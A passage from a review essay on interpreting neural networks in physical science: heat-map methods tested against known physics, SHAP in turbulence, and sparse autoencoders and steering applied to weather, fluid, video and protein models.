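Both benchmarks score heat maps against the formula that generated the data, which the network may not have learned exactly. Because neighbouring cells in the ocean vary together, a network could rely partly on a cell's neighbour and still predict well. An accurate heat map of that network would then score badly. Mamalakis and colleagues used a million examples to keep the difference between network and formula small, but they accept that it can't be zero. Their formula also adds up separate contributions, so it doesn't test cases where inputs interact, which is when integrated gradients and SHAP give different answers.

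### Answers from the equations of motion

Higgs and colleagues took a system whose inputs do interact, the three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a toy model of convection:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

The state (*x*, *y*, *z*) traces a butterfly shape, circling in one wing for a while before crossing to the other. Near the crossing, tiny differences in the state determine which wing comes next. A network learned to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly (R² of 0.9999).

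Because the equations are known, one can compute exactly how a small change now alters the state later, as weather forecasters have long done with tangent-linear and adjoint models. Higgs and colleagues replaced the network's derivatives with these true ones in the formulas for the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, which gave each family of methods its own reference. Excluding the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own family's reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with another family's. Much of the disagreement between heat maps that scientists complain about may therefore come from methods that measure different things.

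More worrying, the network's heat maps agreed least with the physics in the wings, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Near the crossing, errors grow fast, and the network's sensitivities were much closer to the true ones. A gradient map is an exact derivative of the network, so this mismatch comes from what the network learned rather than from the method.

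Forecasters also have adjoint models of real weather, and Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons with them. Baño-Medina and colleagues compared an AI weather model with a physics-based one for the storm Xynthia. Both models' maps traced the storm's strengthening to the same thin filament of moist air, though the AI model's maps were smoother. Tian and colleagues found a much worse match for another AI weather model, GraphCast. Its gradients lacked the expected structure upwind, and its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too strong. There is nothing like an adjoint model for photographs, and nobody can specify how much a dog's ear should matter to a classifier, so in this respect scientists are better placed to test heat maps than the people who invented them.

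### Which failures are peculiar to physical data?

Most of the failures so far are old acquaintances from image research, as Mamalakis and colleagues say themselves.

| Flaw | Image classifiers | Scientific networks |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradients in deep networks | Documented by 2017 | The same, for example in the river counter |
| Scores that depend on where zero lies | Documented by 2017, but zero often means empty background | Worse, because units and reference points are arbitrary |
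| Loss of sign under the α1β0 rule | Tolerable if one only wants evidence for the label | Serious, because opposing effects matter |
| Maps that change after a tiny change in the input | Shown with specially crafted noise | Natural disorder may have the same effect |

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) reports that an imperceptible change to a picture can invalidate the explanations from two popular methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. Someone has to design that change, but Cybinski and Dawid argue in *Beyond Explainability* that in physics, the disorder already present in the data can mislead explanations in the same way. The abstract of their conference talk gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens.

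The example behind the talk is better documented. *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks* (Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues, 2024) studied a chain of sites along which particles hop, with alternating strong and weak links. Depending on which links are stronger, the chain either has states confined to its two ends or doesn't. The network has to tell these two phases apart from a grid in which each column shows where one state is concentrated. Based on the physics, a good network should rely on the ends of the two middle columns.

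They trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All learned the clean chains almost perfectly. On chains with random variations in the links, five networks reproduced the pattern of phases, with an accuracy of about 84%. The other 95 averaged 55%, little better than guessing, even though they had done just as well on clean test data. Adding slightly disordered chains to the training data raised the number of successful networks to 22.

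Cybiński and colleagues made heat maps with class activation mapping, which adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their influence on the label. Heat maps of clean chains, together with an analysis of the networks' internal representations, helped them pick out the networks that had learned the end states and were therefore likely to cope with disorder. These networks are ordinary classifiers with unusual inputs, so the case suggests that heat maps can work on physical data when someone knows what the map should contain.

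Another problem arises when all real inputs obey a rule, as DNA inputs do. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, one for each of A, C, G and T, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. A unit with weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and one with weights (7, 5, 5, 5) and a bias of −5 both output 2 for an A and 0 for any other letter, so they behave identically on every DNA sequence. But input times gradient gives the letter C a score of 0 in the first and 5 in the second. The constant added to all four weights depends largely on chance in training, and it adds noise to the map. Subtracting the average of the four weights removes it and turns both sets into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

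The problem is messier in fluid flows. The turbulence closure's two input maps, vorticity and stream function, determine each other, so the gradient for one with the other held fixed describes a change that no flow can undergo. SHAP can similarly create physically inconsistent inputs when it combines, for example, today's winds with an average pressure map. Image classifiers have this problem too, since a photograph with a grey square pasted on it is unnatural, but physical laws make the violations sharper. Higgs and colleagues consider the problem well established but its effect on realistic Earth models still unmeasured.

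### What SHAP found in turbulence

The most sustained attempt to learn physics from heat maps concerns turbulence near walls. Researchers have long studied a few kinds of structure in these flows, mainly vortices, streaks of fast or slow fluid, and bursts that carry momentum towards or away from the wall. Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*, trained a network to predict how such a flow develops and used SHAP to rank the bursts by importance to the prediction. The most important bursts were not always those that contributed most to the Reynolds shear stress, the usual measure of momentum transport. *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (2024) reports scores for every grid point, and the high-scoring regions only partly match the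 familiar structures.

A region could score highly for reasons that have little to do with the flow, such as the choice of baseline, so high scores alone don't establish new structures. The baseline in this work is a flow without fluctuations, and each score is a fluctuation multiplied by an average gradient, so calm fluid scores near zero by construction. The finding that energetic fluid gets high SHAP scores is therefore at least partly a consequence of how the scores are calculated.

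Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026), in *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, avoid this objection by comparing points with similar fluctuation energy at similar distances from the wall. They also bring in a quantity that doesn't depend on the network, conditional surprisal:

$$S = -\log f(Y \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the velocity along the flow at some point, *Y* is the velocity a moment later at the place the flow has carried it to, and *f* is the probability density of *Y* given *X*, estimated from thousands of simulated snapshots. An unusual change has a high surprisal.

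Near the wall, outside all the familiar structures, SHAP was about 11 times as likely to select a point with high surprisal as one with low surprisal. At a higher Reynolds number, the factor was about 5. Inside the familiar structures, it was only about 1.3. So the fluid that SHAP selects but the classical definitions miss tends to be about to change velocity in an unexpected way.

I find this persuasive as a description, with two reservations. First, the network predicts the later velocity, so some link between its important inputs and unusual velocity changes is not very surprising. Second, the scores concern the network's prediction error, whereas a causal claim about the flow would require disturbing the flow and watching what happens, as other turbulence researchers have done. Reverte-Badillo and colleagues are careful about this distinction. They also acknowledge that, although surprisal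 peaked where fast and slow fluid meet inside the selected regions, much of the excess came from the high energy of the surrounding fluid. Once they matched the energy, the difference from ordinary boundaries of this kind was no longer statistically clear.

### Should climate science move beyond heat maps?

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, think that climate scientists should do more than explain a network after training. They distinguish between knowing that a model performs well, knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, and knowing which part of the model causes a given success or failure. Heat maps can provide only the second kind of knowledge. They consider the third, which they call component-level understanding, a better basis for trusting and repairing a model.

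They base their approach on how climate scientists debug conventional simulations. In the 1990s, several climate models wrongly implied that the ocean in the southern hemisphere carried heat northward. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the models misrepresented clouds. When they replaced the simulated cloud effects with observed ones, the heat transport turned towards the pole. A heat map would not have shown that clouds were the source of the error.

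O'Loughlin and colleagues give three examples from machine learning:

- Beucler and colleagues built layers into a network that force it to conserve energy and water. In a climate 4 degrees warmer than its training data, it did better than an unconstrained network.
- An AI weather model became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced this to a Fourier transform that treats the globe as a flat, repeating rectangle, which goes wrong at the poles. A version for spheres stayed stable for up to a year.
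- Bau and colleagues found units in an image generator that produce trees or doors, and confirmed their role by switching them off.

The first two are convincing cases of engineering, but the knowledge in them came from designers who knew what each part was for. Nobody assigned a function to each of the 930,000 weights in the turbulence closure. The relevant precedent for networks like that is the image generator, which comes from computer vision, so it counts somewhat against the view that lessons from image networks don't carry over. O'Loughlin and colleagues also mention the filter analysis by Subel and colleagues as a way of understanding a network's behaviour. It fits their idea well because it links particular kernels to particular scales of the flow.

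The proposal comes with caveats. Parts of a climate model interact, so the model's behaviour is not the sum of theirs, and a robust statistical relationship can be more useful than knowing how one part works. In the energy example, a network that was merely penalised for violating conservation during training also did well in the warmer climate.

Scientists could keep their heat maps and test them better. Bommer and colleagues proposed five criteria for doing so in climate science, including whether a map stays stable under small changes to the input, whether changing the highlighted inputs changes the prediction, and whether scrambling the network's weights changes the map. O'Loughlin and colleagues consider such tests useful but argue that they only add one layer of input–output analysis to another. Higgs and colleagues point out that near a tipping point a small change should have a large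 effect, so an unstable map may be correct. They add that changing one input at a time can break the physical balance between variables. O'Loughlin and colleagues' argument seems weaker against tests with known answers, because these bring in information from outside the network. But even a map that passes them doesn't identify which part of the network needs fixing.

Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2025), gives a different reason for explaining networks after training. If a network predicts better than existing theory, the data it relies on may differ from what experts expect, and the difference is a hypothesis worth investigating. Knowing how the network uses those data would be better still, but Mengaldo considers full access to that practically out of reach today. The approach requires the heat map to be accurate, reproducible and understandable, and the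 network to have picked up causal relationships. These conditions are demanding, and the causal one assumes much of what researchers would like to find out. In Mengaldo's example, a network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina relies mainly on rising temperatures over the preceding days, a pattern meteorologists already knew. The turbulence work supports the idea better, because the unexpected regions there led to a follow-up with an independent measurement.

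Heat maps are sometimes unnecessary. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, look for solitons, waves that keep their shape and appear as dark dips in images of very cold gases. They consider heat maps of a convolutional network rough visual aids that don't show how each physical feature affects the decision. Their alternative model adds up one learned curve for each of a few physically motivated image features, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so each contribution is visible. It matched or beat the convolutional network. The approach requires physicists to list the relevant features in advance, and nobody has such a list for a turbulence closure.

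## Do scientific models contain the concept-like features found in vision and language models?

A heat map scores a network's inputs but doesn't show what its internal layers represent. Since 2025, researchers have studied those layers in networks that forecast weather and simulate physics, using two tools borrowed from work on language models, sparse autoencoders and steering. They have found internal features that follow cyclones and vortices, and forecasts change when they turn these features up or down. These results are harder to interpret because the same tools also produce tidy-looking features from untrained networks.

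### How the two tools work

Single units are hard to interpret because many of them, as in image classifiers, respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder works with directions instead. It takes the activations *v* at one place in a network and computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly *v* matches each item, called a feature, in a large dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* strongest matches and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds a direction for each feature, and adding up the directions of the remaining features, weighted by their matches, gives $\hat v$, a reconstruction of *v*. The constant *b* is an offset. Training adjusts the matrices and *b* until $\hat v$ is close to *v*, and nobody specifies what the features should mean.

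Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) match them with strengths 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, only the strongest match is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. The first unit is also 3 for the activations (3, 0), which belong to a different feature, so its value alone doesn't identify the feature. A layer can therefore hold more features than units, as long as few of them are active at once.

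Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. Researchers add a multiple of the direction Δ to the activations *a* while the network runs,

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\Delta$$

and compare the outputs for different strengths α. The direction can come from an autoencoder's dictionary. It can also come from subtraction, by taking the average activations for inputs with some property and subtracting the average for inputs without it. Without a test of this kind, a feature that matches cyclones could be a by-product that plays no part in the forecast.

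### Why expect human concepts in physics data?

*Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) explains why a scientific model might not contain such features. People write text using words for their concepts, so a language model can pick those concepts up directly. The labels of an image classifier help in a similar way, since someone decided that "tabby cat" is a category. A simulation is a grid of numbers with no word for "vortex". A network can learn such a concept only indirectly, by inferring the rules behind the numbers, and only if those rules favour the same divisions that physicists make.

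Physicists also disagree about what a feature of a flow is. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, list definitions based on fluid that travels together, patterns that allow a compressed description, and predictability. They doubt that any single definition is enough. A score for how well a network's features match the structures in a flow therefore depends on which definition of structure is used.

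The autoencoder's assumption that activations are sums of a few directions may also suit the atmosphere poorly. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, gives the example of a blocking anticyclone, a high-pressure system that stays put and can cause a heatwave. Blocking doesn't simply increase with pressure, and it may appear only past a threshold. Cheon's autoencoder learns a separate response curve for each feature, and Cheon applied it to a weather model called SONNY. One feature was active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. The closest match from an ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. But both autoencoders had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut, and the ordinary one reconstructed the activations slightly better. Cheon calls the curves essential for interpreting weather models, but that is a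 strong conclusion to draw from two kinds of event in one model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) describes an autoencoder that uses neural operator layers to give each active feature a map of where it occurs. An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature only a single number, its strength. When a handwritten digit moved across a picture, the ordinary autoencoder kept switching features, while the new one kept the same features and shifted their maps. This would suit drifting eddies, but the tests used image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet) and no physics model.

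### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette avoided the problem of moving objects by using one dictionary for every place on the globe. They studied GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points, or nodes, with 512 numbers each, and updates them in 16 layers. The researchers ran it on 40 years of weather, recorded 2.4 billion sets of activations per layer, and trained autoencoders on layer 8. Their main autoencoder has a dictionary of 4,096 features, 32 of which are active at each node.

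Many features varied with the time of day or year. Some were active over deserts in the early morning, for example, and some over rainforests by day. Two rose and fell over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast has no variable for sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other quantities. They add that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that followed cold air over polar seas would have much the same yearly cycle. A sharper test would be to check whether the features also follow the ice in years when there is unusually little of it.

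For cyclones they had an independent answer, a public dataset in which people had outlined storms on weather maps. They scored each feature by F1, which compares the nodes *A* that the feature picks out with the nodes *M* inside a storm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap M|}{|A| + |M|}$$

The best feature, number 3243, matched storms with an F1 score of 0.48. A feature would get this score if, for example, it picked out 50 nodes, the storm covered 50, and 24 were in both. The best single unit scored 0.01, hardly better than guessing. Feature 3243 was active in every major ocean basin where cyclones form, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

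The autoencoder's advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, where a single unit reached 0.30, not far behind the best features. MacMillan and Ouellette think this is because atmospheric rivers depend so strongly on how much vapour the air holds. No feature in any of their autoencoders scored above 0.1 for blocking. This fits Cheon's argument about thresholds, though the two studies used different weather models.

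Some features reflected GraphCast's design rather than the weather. Its nodes come from repeatedly subdividing a 20-sided solid, and nodes from the early subdivisions have more and longer connections than the rest. These features were active in exactly this pattern. The hand-labelled vision transformers also had features that only marked a position in the picture, so both kinds of network have features that reflect their architecture. Such features may matter more in a weather model, because the laws of the atmosphere don't depend on where a designer put the nodes.

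### Turning a hurricane up and down

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed feature 3243 during a forecast. They multiplied its strength by 1 + γ at every node and left everything else in the layer alone, which amounts to

$$v' = v + \gamma\, z_f\, d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength at that node and $d_f$ its direction. Nodes where the feature is inactive don't change, so this can strengthen or weaken an existing storm but can't directly create one.

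They started from Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as it was rapidly intensifying, and ran GraphCast for ten days with seven values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Larger values of γ produced stronger winds and lower pressure. At 0.5, the storm grew without limit and became unphysical. At the other values, it kept roughly its usual path and died out over land.

A network could produce stronger winds without the pressure to match. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward force from the low pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

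$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f\,v_\theta$$

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ the wind around the eye, *g* gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate γ, the altered storms kept this balance and roughly conserved mass. I think this is good evidence that the feature plays a part in GraphCast's forecasts of hurricane strength.

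This result is weaker evidence that feature 3243 itself contains the physics of a hurricane. Eight more layers follow the change, and the forecast then feeds into the next step, so the rest of the network could restore the balance whatever one adds. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, which they call self-repair. Scaling other features active in the storm by the same amount would help separate the two explanations, but they don't report such runs.

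### Five dictionaries for one layer

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The TopK type, which MacMillan and Ouellette used, varied more with the starting weights than an older type did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

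Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, repeated the GraphCast analysis with five random starts. They used 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 and computed F1 separately every six hours. In their reference dictionary, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.51, and the next three had 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15. Across the five dictionaries, the best score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Its lead over the second-best score ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, so one dictionary had no clear best feature. Every dictionary had a cyclone feature, but its index, rank and accompanying features differed between dictionaries.

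They also asked how widely each property of a storm is spread over the dictionary. If feature *i* accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total score for some property, the effective number of features is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective number of features is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four features share it equally. In the reference dictionary it was about 19 for a storm's position, 60 for the shape of its pressure field and 700 for its intensity, so there is no small set of "intensity features". Scaling one feature did make Ida stronger, but a feature can influence a property without being where the network represents it.

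The findings aren't arbitrary, even though the dictionaries change between training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that in language models, the features that reappear across runs carry most of the useful signal. The features that don't reappear still lie in the same region of the activation space, so different runs may be dividing that region differently. On this reading, GraphCast represents cyclones reproducibly, but "feature 3243" is partly a product of chance in one training run.

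### Vortices, diffusion and speed in Walrus

Fear and colleagues studied Walrus, the model for many fluid-like systems whose design came from image research. They looked for features by subtracting activations instead of using an autoencoder. For vortices, they sorted simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, into runs with vortices and smooth runs. They averaged the activations of Walrus's last processing block over each group and took the difference as the vortex direction.

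Subtracting this direction from a flow with two vortices smoothed them away. That alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an intervention that merely set those changes to zero would also keep the starting state smooth. Fear and colleagues therefore added the direction to a smooth flow, and vortices formed. The same method gave a diffusion direction, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and a speed direction, from identical simulations sampled at different frame rates, which made a vortex form earlier or later.

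They then moved two of the directions to other systems, averaged over space so that only the mix of channels remained.

| Direction from shear flow | New system | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex | Fluid heated from below | Convection starts earlier and grows larger |
| Vortex | Colliding gases with shock waves | More and larger swirls, mostly along the shocks |
| Vortex | Two reacting chemicals | Drifting spots turn into spirals |
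| Speed | Colliding gases with shock waves | Shock fronts move faster |

Fear and colleagues find the chemical result the most surprising, since that system has no moving fluid and therefore no vortices. They suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation. A more ordinary explanation is that the chemical system already forms spots, mazes or spirals depending on its settings, so almost any steady push might shift it from one of these patterns to another. Repeating the experiment with random directions of equal size would show how often spirals appear anyway.

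They leave open whether the altered flows are physically valid, because it is hard to say what a vortex should look like in a flow that would not naturally have one. Encouragingly, the changes affected pressure and velocity together and tended to appear where a physicist would expect them. But when they kept the spatial pattern of the vortex direction, subtracting it inverted the pressure field, although a weaker vortex should have flattened it. The further a flow was from forming vortices naturally, the more strongly they had to apply the direction, until the velocity and pressure fields became badly distorted. MacMillan and Ouellette's force balance was a stricter check, and something similar should be possible here because the equations behind each simulation are known.

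### Features from networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A second language model described each feature in words, and the feature's score measured how well that model could tell, from the description alone, whether highlighted words activate the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suspect this happens because text already consists of rare, distinct items, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

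Most of the random models' features responded to only one word or a few at every depth, though, while the trained models' features covered a wider range of words in deeper layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared how features relate to one another and also found very little similarity between random and trained models. Trained networks do contain something that random ones lack, but the usual interpretability scores may not detect it.

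The same worry applies to weather models, because a cyclone is rare, compact and extreme in the raw wind and pressure maps, and a random network might well preserve that signal. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast and found that its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms. This weakens any argument from rhythm alone, including the one about sea ice. The autoencoder's most active features mostly marked regions of the globe, while those from the trained model looked much more like weather patterns. However, they compared the two sets by eye and give no cyclone F1 for the untrained model, which would show how much of the 0.48 comes from training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a complementary control, in which parts of the autoencoder itself keep their random starting values.

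A network that failed at its task can also serve as a control. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) examined physics-informed networks, which take a position and a time and return the solution of an equation at that point. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on the last hidden layer, which has 128 units, and compared each feature with physical quantities from independent solutions. The table gives the error of each network's solution. Its last column compares how widely the effects spread when a feature matched to a physical quantity is removed and when similar random features are removed. A positive number means that removing the random features had a more concentrated effect.

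| Equation | Error of the network | Best correlation with a physical quantity | Spread, matched minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 3% | 0.85 | −0.025 |
| Schrödinger (quantum waves) | 12% | 0.88 | −0.013 |
| Burgers (simple fluid with shocks) | 21% | 0.79 | +0.005 |
| Slow convection | 27% | 0.84 | +0.049 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 93% | 0.68 | +0.043 |
| Fast convection | 95% | 0.94 | +0.125 |

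The best match was to *x* − 30*t*, the moving coordinate that the true solution depends on, and it occurred in the network that got its solution almost entirely wrong. Over a strip two units wide, this quantity changes by 2 with position and by 30 with each unit of time, so it is nearly the same as time, which is one of the network's two inputs. A feature that merely rises or falls with time would score very well without capturing any physics.

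It is hard to accept the removal experiments by Patil and colleagues as causal evidence, because the network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer. Removing a feature changes the output at each point by the feature's strength there times a constant, so the effect has the same shape as the feature by construction. By their own definition, random features were more concentrated than the learned ones for four of the six equations, though they describe the comparison as favourable. Autoencoders trained from different random starts also learned mostly different directions. The average similarity of matched directions was 0.33 to 0.37, and by a rough calculation two sets of random directions of this size would reach about 0.25.

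### Physical quantities in video models

Video-generating models fall somewhere between models of photographs and models of simulations, and one study of them has unusually good controls. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) rendered short videos with a physics simulator, so they knew the exact speed, direction, momentum and gravity in each. They added noise to the videos, ran them through three open models (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0), and fitted linear formulas, called probes, to predict each quantity from the activations. They also fitted probes to the models' inputs for comparison.

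Comparing probes on a model's input with probes on its activations helps separate what the model computes from what it receives. Gravity can't be determined from a single frame, and a probe on one frame's worth of noise-free input had an R² of only about 0.1. Probes on the corresponding activations reached 0.41 to 0.81. The information about gravity was concentrated in the 1 to 2% of positions on the moving object. After a simple rescaling, probes for the video models Wan and CogVideoX still worked when the ball was replaced by a can or the camera moved, but those for Open-Sora mostly didn't.

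Steering worked for the direction a ball rolls but failed for the other quantities tried. Pushing the activations toward "right" reversed balls that would have rolled left, while pushing them toward "left", as a control, reversed none. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read states, such as speed, not the laws that connect them. Video models often generate videos that break those laws, even when a probe can read the correct speed from their activations.

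### Do simple features come first?

In image classifiers, recognisable features also follow an order, with simple, widely useful ones near the input and specialised ones near the output. Most studies of scientific networks can't test for this order because they looked at a single layer: layer 8 in MacMillan and Ouellette's work, the last processing block of Walrus, and the last hidden layer in the physics-informed networks.

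Liu and colleagues examined all 16 layers of GraphCast, but only for cyclones. Every layer had a feature that followed the storms. Up to layer 7, each layer's best cyclone feature matched a storm's current position at least as well as its position six hours later, and from layer 8 onwards it matched the later position better. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) instead passes the activations of intermediate layers straight to a model's final decoding step, which turns them into weather maps. According to Liu and colleagues, forecasts decoded from GraphCast this way improve gradually from layer to layer.

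Features appear in yet another order in video models. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that speed and acceleration are readable from the earliest layers but direction only in later ones, and that such quantities are clearest in the middle layers and fade towards the output. This order does not run from simple to complex, since acceleration is no simpler than direction. A forecasting network also has to output the same kind of maps it takes in, so there is less reason than in a classifier to expect its most abstract content in the final layers. The evidence is thin, but so far it supports the idea that these models contain recognisable features much better than the idea that those features run from simple to complex.

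### The model or the world?

Protein models have given some of the most promising results. ESM-2 learned from the amino-acid sequences of proteins, which are more like text than wind maps are. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained on its activations recover features that match known binding sites and structural motifs. Models of single cells, such as Geneformer and scGPT, have done worse. Their internal circuits reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which, and they don't outperform simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

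Posner and colleagues conclude from this mixed record that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". If training rewards only prediction, a network need not organise what it learns around the mechanisms that scientists look for, and no tool can extract an explanation that the network doesn't contain. They want designers to build such mechanisms into the network from the start.

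*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then retrained it on a small dataset to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up quickly, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The law that best described its predictions was nonsensical and differed from one slice of the data to another.

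The test is demanding, since one can predict an orbit without computing a force, as Kepler did. It also measures how the model adapts to retraining, so it can't rule out a representation that the model doesn't use when retrained. But it does expose a weakness of probes. Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions of a system can all be read from the activations, a probe can't tell which of them the model uses.

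Accuracy isn't a reliable sign that a model has learned the right physics either. In *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained several neural operators to predict how waves spread. For this problem, one can calculate exactly which parts of the starting state affect each later point, and some of the models had learned roughly the right pattern. One design, FNO, had a smaller prediction error than a rival (2.77% against 3.00%), but its pattern was visibly further from the correct one.

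Interpreting the model is enough for some purposes, such as helping a forecaster decide whether to trust GraphCast's hurricane forecasts. The objection applies to the larger hope, expressed by MacMillan and Ouellette, that such features could reveal new physical pathways. So far, researchers have confirmed features by comparing them with things they could already name, like cyclones, binding sites and the speed of a ball, and that method can't confirm an unfamiliar feature. GraphCast is also too sensitive to moisture, at least by one comparison, so an unfamiliar feature in it could just as well come from a flaw in the model as from an undiscovered physical process. To tell which, someone would have to look for the feature's counterpart in observations, as the turbulence researchers did when they checked their heat maps against a quantity computed without the network.
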